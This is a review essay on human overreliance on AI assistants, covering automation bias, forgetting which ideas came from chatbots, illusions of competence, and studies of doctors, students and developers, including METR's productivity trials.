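Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested whether people remember what they did alone and what they did with a chatbot. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans, and asked for five ideas per problem, each in one to three keywords. For half the problems, people had to copy their ideas from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot half the time. About a week later, they reread the sentences and said whether they had come up with each idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written each sentence alone or with AI.

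| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written up the chatbot's ideas in their own words, they claimed 62% of those ideas as their own, so they were worse than chance at judging whose ideas they were. Their average confidence in these judgments was 80 out of 100, and was hardly higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

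But people also credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. They seem to have used the wording to judge whose idea it was, and over half said they had relied on writing style. If the four combinations are weighted equally, people claimed about 60% of the ideas and about 50% of the sentences, when half of each were theirs. So people were often confused, and they had a moderate bias in their own favour for ideas only.

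A statistical model that separates memory from guesswork gave similar results. People remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognized, compared with 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they tended to claim ideas as their own and attribute sentences to the AI.

This is good evidence that people forget what a chatbot contributed, at least after a week. Zindulka and colleagues did not ask whether participants came to think of themselves as more inventive, so they tested only the first half of the argument about borrowed knowledge.

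### The LLM fallacy

Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, make the whole argument about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. They define the fallacy as mistaking work done with a model's help for evidence of one's independent competence. Suppose someone sends a faultless letter in Portuguese, written mostly by a chatbot, and concludes that her Portuguese is good. She has committed the fallacy, but she has not over-relied on the advice, because the advice was right.

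Kim and colleagues set three conditions for a user to mistake the model's knowledge for her own. The model must produce something that would otherwise take expertise, the exchange must be so smooth that she does not notice who did what, and the result must read like skilled work. They expect her to misjudge herself for several reasons. Her prompts and the model's replies run together, so she cannot easily tell which part was hers. Fluent text feels like a sign of ability. She also does less of the thinking, which gives her less evidence of her own skill, and she cannot see how the model reached its answer.

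The definition and this causal account are conceptual. Kim and colleagues describe patterns in coding, hiring and education, but say these patterns are not controlled validation. They leave the basic experiment of comparing how competent people think they are with and without a model's help to future work. The studies they cite test parts of the account, such as whether outside help causes overconfidence.

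One piece of evidence they cite, work by Draxler and colleagues (2024) on AI ghostwriting, counts against their view. In it, people who did not feel that they owned a text still declared themselves its author. A job applicant who lists a skill she has only with a chatbot's help may likewise know that she is exaggerating. If so, her CV would mislead an employer, but she would not be overestimating her own ability.

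The findings about search engines also may not apply to chatbots. Ward found less confusion when a source was slow or showed more context, and a chatbot often takes several seconds and replies in another voice. But a chatbot can supply the idea, the argument and the wording, and can rewrite the user's own text, while a search engine only supplies facts. Zindulka and colleagues found the most confusion about whose ideas were whose when people and chatbots shared the work in this way.

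Koch proposes a related idea, which he calls metacognitive decoupling. He argues that when people use AI, their output improves much more than their understanding, and their opinion of themselves rises about as much as their output. Their calibration therefore gets worse, or at least fails to improve. Ana scores 10 alone and 13 with the assistant. If she learns nothing from it and her opinion of herself follows her output, she will think she could score 13 alone, 3 more than she really would.

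Koch cites a field experiment that provides evidence for the gap between output and understanding. Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave school students a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Compared with the control group, students who used a basic version did 48% better while they had it and 17% worse on later tests without it.

Overreliance on AI would involve an illusion of competence if people's opinion of their own ability followed their output, but that claim is much less well tested. Koch offers it as part of a working model and derives propositions for others to test. His central evidence is the study by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people overestimated the scores they had earned with a chatbot. But a person could overestimate such a score without overrating their own ability.

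There is still little research on AI and thinking. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers, of which 21 were about AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports, which alone cannot reveal an illusion of competence.

### Comparing oneself with a weaker performer

AI can also make people more confident when they know who did the work. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, showed people a joke, a drawing, a poem or a story and told them that either an AI or another survey participant had made it. Only the stated author differed. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could do better.

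Participants were consistently more confident in their own creativity when they thought the work was an AI's. For a little-known poem by Robert Frost, their confidence averaged 3.74 when the poem was labeled as an AI's and 2.91 when it was labeled as a person's. The difference was about half a point for a joke and just over a point for a story. Participants also rated the AI as less able than the human author. Reich and Teeny conclude that people felt more creative because they were comparing themselves with a weaker performer.

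This confidence affected what people did. After reading the story, 23.5% of those who thought an AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of the others. In another experiment, everyone wrote a caption for a cartoon after seeing one by an AI or a person. Those who had seen the "AI" caption rated their own captions as funnier than the other group rated theirs (3.52 against 3.16), but three coders who did not know which group had written each caption found no difference between the groups (1.92 against 1.98).

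A weakness of the main measure is that answers to "Could you have come up with a better joke?" depend partly on what people think of the joke, and they may think less of a joke by an AI. Their ratings of their own captions are better evidence that they thought more of themselves. The main experiments also compared an AI author with a human one and had no group that saw unattributed work, so the human label may have lowered confidence as much as the AI label raised it.

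The effect disappeared for factual writing. When people read a description of what rain is and how it forms, their confidence that they could write a better one averaged 3.05 when the text was labeled as AI-written and 3.03 when it was labeled as human-written. In the same experiment, the averages for a story about rain were 5.36 and 4.37. People thought AI and humans were about equally good at factual writing, so they had no weaker performer to compare themselves with.

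The comparison and borrowed-knowledge explanations therefore lead to different predictions. People can borrow knowledge only from an assistant they use, and the better its work, the more they have to take credit for. They can compare themselves with AI without using it, as Reich and Teeny's participants did when they only looked at a piece of work, and the comparison should raise their confidence less as their opinion of AI rises. In two follow-up studies of 800 people each, participants were less confident in themselves when Reich and Teeny described the author, whether AI or human, as having more emotional depth or authenticity. Comparison may well affect how people feel about their jokes and stories, but it probably explains little of the overconfidence of people who use AI for quizzes, reasoning problems or financial facts.

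## The view that the error is trust in the machine

Users may also go wrong because they think too highly of the assistant. Someone who believes a program is almost always right has little reason to check it, so she accepts its mistakes. Her opinion of herself need not change. Ben, for example, overrated the assistant but not himself.

This explanation comes from research on automation bias, which began with studies of cockpits and control rooms. It has more experiments behind it than the other views, and many of those experiments measured people's behavior instead of asking them about it.

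### Errors of omission and commission

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two mistakes that people make with automated aids. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission when they follow the aid's wrong instruction even though other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. These students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to announce an event, they noticed it 59% of the time, while students without a computer noticed 97% of the same events. When the computer made a recommendation that the gauges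 contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), a message announced an engine fire, but none of the other signs of a fire appeared. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down, although pilots had said that such a message alone would not be enough. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. They had trusted the warning and wrongly believed they had checked it.

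*Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or consider all of it. People can make that effort if they have a reason to. In a later experiment by the same group, students who expected to have to justify their performance made fewer of these errors.

### Attention, workload and trust

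*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both errors by how people divide their attention. An operator with several jobs to do cannot watch everything, so she watches whatever seems most likely to need her. If an aid has worked well so far, she gives it less attention and her other tasks more. Usually nothing goes wrong, which seems to confirm her choice, so she watches the aid even less. A failure can break this cycle only if she notices it.

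On this account, complacency should appear mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that it does. They found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it.

Trust matters because it affects whether users think an assistant's answers are worth checking. Suppose checking an answer takes a minute and fixing a missed error takes half an hour. If the assistant is wrong once in 100 answers, a user spends 100 minutes checking for every error she finds, so checking isn't worth it. If it is wrong once in ten, she spends only ten minutes per error and should check everything. A user whose only mistake is to think the assistant is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate will sensibly stop checking, and will lose much more time fixing errors than she saves.

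But people can also look at the evidence without taking it in. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. For cancers the program failed to mark, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes moved over these images almost as before, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, each lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain the drop in detection, so many of the readers probably looked at the right place but thought less about what they saw.

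These were errors of omission, and the readers did not make the matching errors of commission. When the program marked a healthy image as suspicious, they cleared it 39% of the time, compared with 21% when they read it unaided. Readers can examine and reject a specific mark, which they can't do when the program marks nothing. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with the program's mistakes.

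### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested errors of commission in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they said was a new AI program. The program did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

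| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The table overstates the harm from bad advice, though, because the radiologists had AI advice in both columns, and some of the difference must come from good advice raising the scores in the left-hand column. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of programs in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

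It is also unclear whether the radiologists' error was specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. People who are unsure may defer to any adviser who seems competent. If so, automation bias is partly an ordinary habit of taking advice.

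Language models give their advice in fluent prose, with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. Half received the chatbot's recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

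The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. That would be a large effect for advice the doctors were free to ignore, especially as NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of them consulted the advice.

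The course clearly did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice. It may still have helped, but every doctor in the trial had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Every doctor was also offered advice, so we can't tell from the trial how much the flawed advice lowered their scores compared with working alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 doctors' answers with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the model, even though they over-relied on it. When the model contradicted a doctor's wrong answer with a right one, the doctor switched 64.3% of the time. When it contradicted a right answer with a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time and so gave it up in roughly a third of these cases.

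How readily they switched depended on whether the model's answer came with a citation that supported it:

| Model's answer | Doctors who switched from wrong to right | Doctors who switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |

When the advice came with a citation, doctors were much more willing to accept good advice, but their willingness to accept bad advice rose even more. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 26 points to 12, so doctors were more trusting and less selective. A citation gives doctors information about the model's answer but not about their own skill, so this result fits the view that the error lies in trust. The evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison, because the answers with citations may have been more convincing in other ways.

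Doctors who give the same wrong answer as an AI have not necessarily followed its advice. In the randomized study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestions in 56.9% of cases when the doctors could see the suggestions and in 40.4% when they could not. The difference could be due to chance. Some cases mislead people and programs in the same way, and researchers who only counted agreement would have attributed all of it to the AI.

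### Cognitive surrender

That problem affects the best-known recent experiments on chatbots. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps thinking about the whole.

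Shaw and Nave tested 1,372 people in three studies, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

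In the first study, 359 people tried to solve puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Reading the last figure as an overreliance rate of 80% would overstate the harm, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better guide. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, they lost 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 correct answers per 100 consultations. That is still a lot of harm, but it is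 about a third of the 80% rate.

Shaw and Nave also inferred "surrender" from people's answers. They counted a person as surrendering if she consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which happened in 73.2% of the cases where it misled someone or could have. A person who thought hard and was still misled would count too.

People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it, at 77.0% compared with 65.3%. They were also more accurate, solving about 51% of the puzzles overall, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy, so the gap between the two widened from about 20 points to about 26. In the third study, which asked about each answer separately, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong, although their accuracy differed by almost 37 points. They were still more often right when they felt surer.

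Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were in the answers they had submitted, many of which came from the chatbot. A person who trusts the chatbot will be sure of its answers even if she has a low opinion of her own reasoning. The rise in confidence therefore doesn't show whether people were overrating themselves, like Ana, or the assistant, like Ben.

Other results suggest that trust plays a part. In the first study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But they filled in the scale after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

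*Warning people about the risk of AI error* gives better evidence that beliefs about a machine affect how people use it. Participants classified images of cells with the help of an AI that made mistakes on one type of image. Participants told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13% of these images, compared with 20% for those told it was right 80% of the time and 29% for those told nothing about its accuracy. The two descriptions are equivalent, and neither mentions the participant's own ability, but people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes when the description drew attention to them. That description did not make them do worse when the AI was right.

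Shaw and Nave's third study showed that people can check more when they have a reason to. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%. Even those with the incentives and feedback still accepted most of its mistakes. Because the money and the feedback came together, the study can't show which of them helped.

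### What people say about their own checking

In the most widely cited evidence from ordinary work, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more.

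Both results fit the view that trust in the machine is the problem, and the second fits poorly with the view that self-confidence is. But *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI does to people's skills, points out that the critical thinking was self-reported. The survey did not test whether the AI's output contained errors or whether the workers caught them, so it did not measure overreliance. Workers who consider themselves capable may also like to describe themselves as critical thinkers. And workers who trusted the AI may have used it for routine tasks that needed little thought.

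Experiments that recorded both reported trust and behaviour show that the two can differ widely. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, people reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Their trust ratings alone would have suggested that they could tell good advice from bad fairly well.

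*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a related problem among 185 medical students. AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups rated it as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. Contrary to what the borrowed-knowledge view would predict, they did not seem to mistake the AI's contribution for their own, though they gave their ratings without the week's delay that made people forget which ideas were their own.

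### Why overconfident people reject advice

The two views differ on what happens when a user and an assistant reach different answers. A sensible user goes with whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right. Suppose that when Carla and her assistant disagree, the assistant is right 60% of the time, Carla is right 30% of the time, and both are wrong otherwise. If she thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time, she will always defer to it and accept all its mistakes. If she instead overrates herself and thinks she is right 70% of the time, she will always overrule it, accepting none of its mistakes but losing the benefit of its correct answers. Overrating oneself should therefore reduce overreliance.

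He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found this pattern in their study of 249 people. Overconfident savers also tend to follow AI advice less. Koch also cites Ma and colleagues (2024), who found that people whose self-confidence was more accurate relied on AI more sensibly and did better with it.

Experts often have reason to trust their own judgment, but they can trust it too much. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors kept their own diagnosis or chose a third one 34% of the time, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior ones. Only 42% of the professors' final diagnoses were correct when they rejected the AI's. Across all the doctors, 32% were correct when they rejected the AI's diagnosis and 96% when they accepted it. According to an essay reported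 in Medical Economics, distrust of algorithmic advice is strongest among highly trained experts.

Doctors also make less use of language models than the experiments with planted errors might suggest. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why they gained so little, but some may have dismissed good suggestions. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in working clinics, experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 92% of its outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, so they were not deferring blindly to the model. Busy clinicians can have many reasons for ignoring an alert, however, and the trial did not measure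 their opinion of themselves.

Overreliance and an illusion of competence can still occur in the same person if she follows the advice first and takes credit for it afterwards. Suppose Carla relies too much on the assistant because she doubts herself, and gets good results. If she then forgets how much of the work was the assistant's, she will think she has become good at the task. She should be more willing to overrule the assistant the next time they disagree. That would reduce the reliance that made her overconfident, so her overconfidence should limit itself unless her trust in the assistant also rises.

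Overreliance may not limit itself if a user never notices a disagreement with the AI. Ear doctors who had to give a diagnosis before they saw the AI's knew when the two differed. Many chatbot users ask before they have formed a view, so they have no answer of their own to defend, however highly they rate themselves. Cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they see or accept advice, works partly by getting them to form their own answer.

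Carla may also overrate her ability to catch the assistant's mistakes. If she thinks she would have noticed an error, she will take not noticing one as a sign that the answer is right, and her overconfidence would make her rely on the assistant more. The pilots who remembered seeing signs of a fire when there were none made a similar mistake about their own checking. Researchers could test for this overconfidence by asking users how many of the assistant's errors they think they caught and comparing that with the number they did catch.

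## The view that users learn what the tool does for them

Ana overrated herself and Ben overrated the assistant, but both may have done so only because they were new to it. A new user has little to go on except the assistant's reputation. As she uses the assistant, she sees what it gets right and how she manages without it, so her estimates should improve. If so, many experiments exaggerate the problem, because they give people a tool for half an hour and test them before they have had time to learn.

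Moore and Healy's formula gives a reason to expect that users will learn what the tool does for them. With practice, people should get a clearer impression of how they did and rely less on what they expected.

### Students who had just used AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. In the experiment, 211 Middlebury College students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half of the sessions allowed AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI and came back about a week later for a longer test and another essay, again without AI.

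The students who had been free to use AI learned more. On the immediate test, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. Rule-breaking on the first test may account for about a fifth of the first gain, and the second gain just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked the students how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. They also asked the same questions about other students.

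| | Students without AI | Students with AI | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of own score | 37.8% | 37.2% | 51.2% |
| Estimated gain from AI for oneself | 25.5 points | 3.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Estimated gain from AI for others | 14.2 points | 11.2 points | 3.9 points |

The students who had worked without AI thought it would have helped them more than six times as much as it really helped. Those who had been allowed to use it were almost exactly right on average. About 30% of them never used it, so zero was the sensible answer for them, but they can't explain the difference between the groups. If they had all answered zero and the users had believed what the other group believed, the average would have been about 18 points (0.7 × 25.5), not 3.

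The first row of the table counts against the illusion of competence. Both groups underestimated their own scores by 13 or 14 points, and the students who had used AI guessed no higher than the rest. They had also rated their knowledge of the topic no higher straight after studying it. These results come from a randomized comparison of what people thought of their own unaided ability, which Barber and Odean never had.

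It is less clear what the students learned from. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so most of those who guessed 25.5 points were not newcomers, and everyday use had still left them with an estimate that was far too high. The other group had also studied this topic with AI and then taken a test on it without AI. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than "experience corrects the error", because the experience that seems to have worked included an unaided test.

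It is also uncertain whether the students with AI perceived its effect. A student who takes credit for the assistant's help will also say that it made little difference, and when the true effect is small, she will look accurate. The size of the gain is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 8 points. However, Contractor and Reyes reported in a July 2026 version of the paper that the subgroups that gained most from AI also thought they had gained most, which is some evidence that students did perceive the effect.

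Whatever they learned, they hardly applied it to anyone else. Suppose their impression of AI's effect was correct, at 3.9 points, and that they had started with the same expectations as the other group. Moore and Healy's formula then gives the weight they still put on their expectations. For their own gain it is about zero. For other people's gain it is

w = (11.2 − 3.9) ÷ (14.2 − 3.9) ≈ 0.7

So a student could find out that AI had done little for her and go on believing that it did a great deal for her classmates.

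### What accurate self-knowledge is worth

If experience teaches people how good they are, they should use AI better. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much better people use AI when they know their own ability. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. For half the photographs, 493 participants also saw an AI's estimate. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and the participants knew it was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

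Each person received a score for ability (the percentage of photographs they got right without advice) and one for calibration (how close their average confidence on those photographs came to that percentage). About four in five people were overconfident when they worked alone.

Advice raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Less able people gained more from it. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points. Overconfident people lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, and underconfident people mainly on those where it was wrong. This is what one would expect if people weigh advice against their opinion of their own ability. Even with the AI's help, 68% of people did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

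Caplin and colleagues then estimated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They fitted an equation that predicts a person's accuracy from her ability and calibration, with different coefficients for working with and without AI. For any two people who both have AI, the predicted difference in accuracy is

gap = a × (difference in ability) + c × (difference in calibration)

where a and c are the coefficients for people with AI. If everyone is perfectly calibrated, the second term disappears. They measured inequality as the gap between the person a quarter of the way up the ranking and the person three quarters of the way up, in percentage points of accuracy:

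| | Actual calibration | Perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.84 | 5.80 |
| With AI | 3.86 | 2.30 |

AI narrowed the gap by 34%, and would narrow it by 61% if everyone judged themselves correctly. Better calibration matters a good deal with AI because the least able people, who had the most to gain from the AI's advice, were also among the worst calibrated, so they were poorly placed to see that they needed it. Without AI, better calibration changes almost nothing, because there is no advice to accept or reject.

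The 61% is a prediction that assumes making someone calibrated would help her as much as already being calibrated helps others. It may also be too high. Someone who by chance guessed badly on the photographs without advice would look less able and more overconfident than she is, which exaggerates the link between low ability and overconfidence.

The study provides only half of the evidence needed for the view that users learn. It shows that self-knowledge is beneficial, but the participants got no feedback at any point, so the experiment can't show that using AI leads to self-knowledge. Caplin and colleagues do cite training that improves calibration, some of it in under an hour.

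### Two tasks with a chatbot

In an experiment from *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), practice made people's beliefs about what the tool did for them slightly less accurate. The paper's three studies, with 2,691 participants in total, used small tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a misspelled word or writing a thank-you message.

One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them against a hidden timer.

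| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take them alone. Like Ben, they misjudged how long the tasks would take with the chatbot, specifically the time spent using it. Writing the request took about 49 seconds, and waiting for and reading the reply took about 38. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower. People correctly predicted how much mental effort the tasks would take with the chatbot, but overestimated the effort of doing them alone. So they did misjudge themselves, but in a way that made them look less capable than they were.

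To see whether practice would help, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with the chatbot, while others did two tasks alone or filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although this was generally true.

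The effect on beliefs was small, roughly a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and most people in both groups still leaned towards the right answer. Two tasks are also very little practice, and some people may have kept using the chatbot out of habit and justified it afterwards. But the experiment does show how people can use a tool without learning what it does for them. No one saw the timer or did the same task both with and without the chatbot, so those who used it learned how it felt to use but not how long it took.

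### Developers who thought they were faster

Professionals working on their own projects can make the same mistake. In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks done by 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) expresses the same gap between forecast and result as tasks taking about 56% longer than the programmers had expected (1.19 ÷ 0.76).

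Months of work moved their estimate by only 4 points, though it was off by 43. This is a serious problem for the idea that people notice what a tool does for them, because these were skilled people who knew their projects well and had done similar tasks with and without AI.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with it. In that trial, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits the figure was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

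Both figures are probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged people from taking part. METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026 but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much.

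Improvements in the tools complicate any test of whether users learn. A programmer who believed throughout 2025 that AI made her 20% faster may have been wrong in the spring and about right by the winter because the tools had improved, without having learned anything. To show that users learn, researchers would have to measure both beliefs and results over time, so follow-up trials that measure only results aren't enough.

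Surveys suggest that the beliefs have kept rising too. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the value of their work, which quick but unimportant tasks are less likely to inflate, ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. They may really have gained more, since skill with a tool should help. But if experience mainly corrected exaggeration, we would expect them to report smaller gains.

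METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this made their estimates more accurate. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that their work suits AI less well. If METR is right, the staff learned from a measurement of other people, which they could not have got by using the tools themselves.

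Some users distinguish between liking a tool and being helped by it. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of engineers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, 86% were satisfied, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Users also differ in how their checking habits change. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. In the second survey, one recalled being much more cautious and checking more facts six months earlier, while another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct and secure. Less checking could mean that a developer has learned where the assistant is reliable, or that she has stopped looking for errors.

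### Did people notice what they had not learned?

A person can also be wrong about what she will be able to do without the assistant. In a study by Bastani and colleagues, school students who practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did worse than the control group once they no longer had it. Contractor and Reyes compare this result with later work and find that the effect depends largely on what people ask the assistant to do.

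Bastani and colleagues (2025) also tested a version of the tutor that gave teacher-written hints and withheld answers. Contractor and Reyes put its advantage over the basic version at 0.18 standard deviations on later tests. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that using AI to learn a new programming library greatly lowered software developers' scores on an unaided test. Those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who had it do the work for them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people who had asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on unaided problems than people who had asked for answers. Participants in the last two studies chose how to use the assistant, so some of the difference may come from existing differences between the people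 who made each choice.

The test scores in the three studies can't show whether these people noticed. A student in the basic-tutor group may have been shocked by the exam or expected to do badly. A developer who let the assistant write everything may have known she was learning nothing and preferred to finish early. Only those who thought they had learned would have an illusion of competence. The loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues report could make such an illusion harder to correct, since people who give up quickly find out less about what they could have solved.

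Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge straight after studying. The students with AI gave themselves about the same ratings as the others, but then scored 7.2 points higher. This suggests that people are poor at noticing gains in their learning, and they might well miss losses too.

The students who had AI do the work for them are the most likely to have fooled themselves. In the first session, their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote without AI, they had no advantage. But only 9% of the AI users, about six people, were in this group, and they had too few scores on the second test to show a loss.

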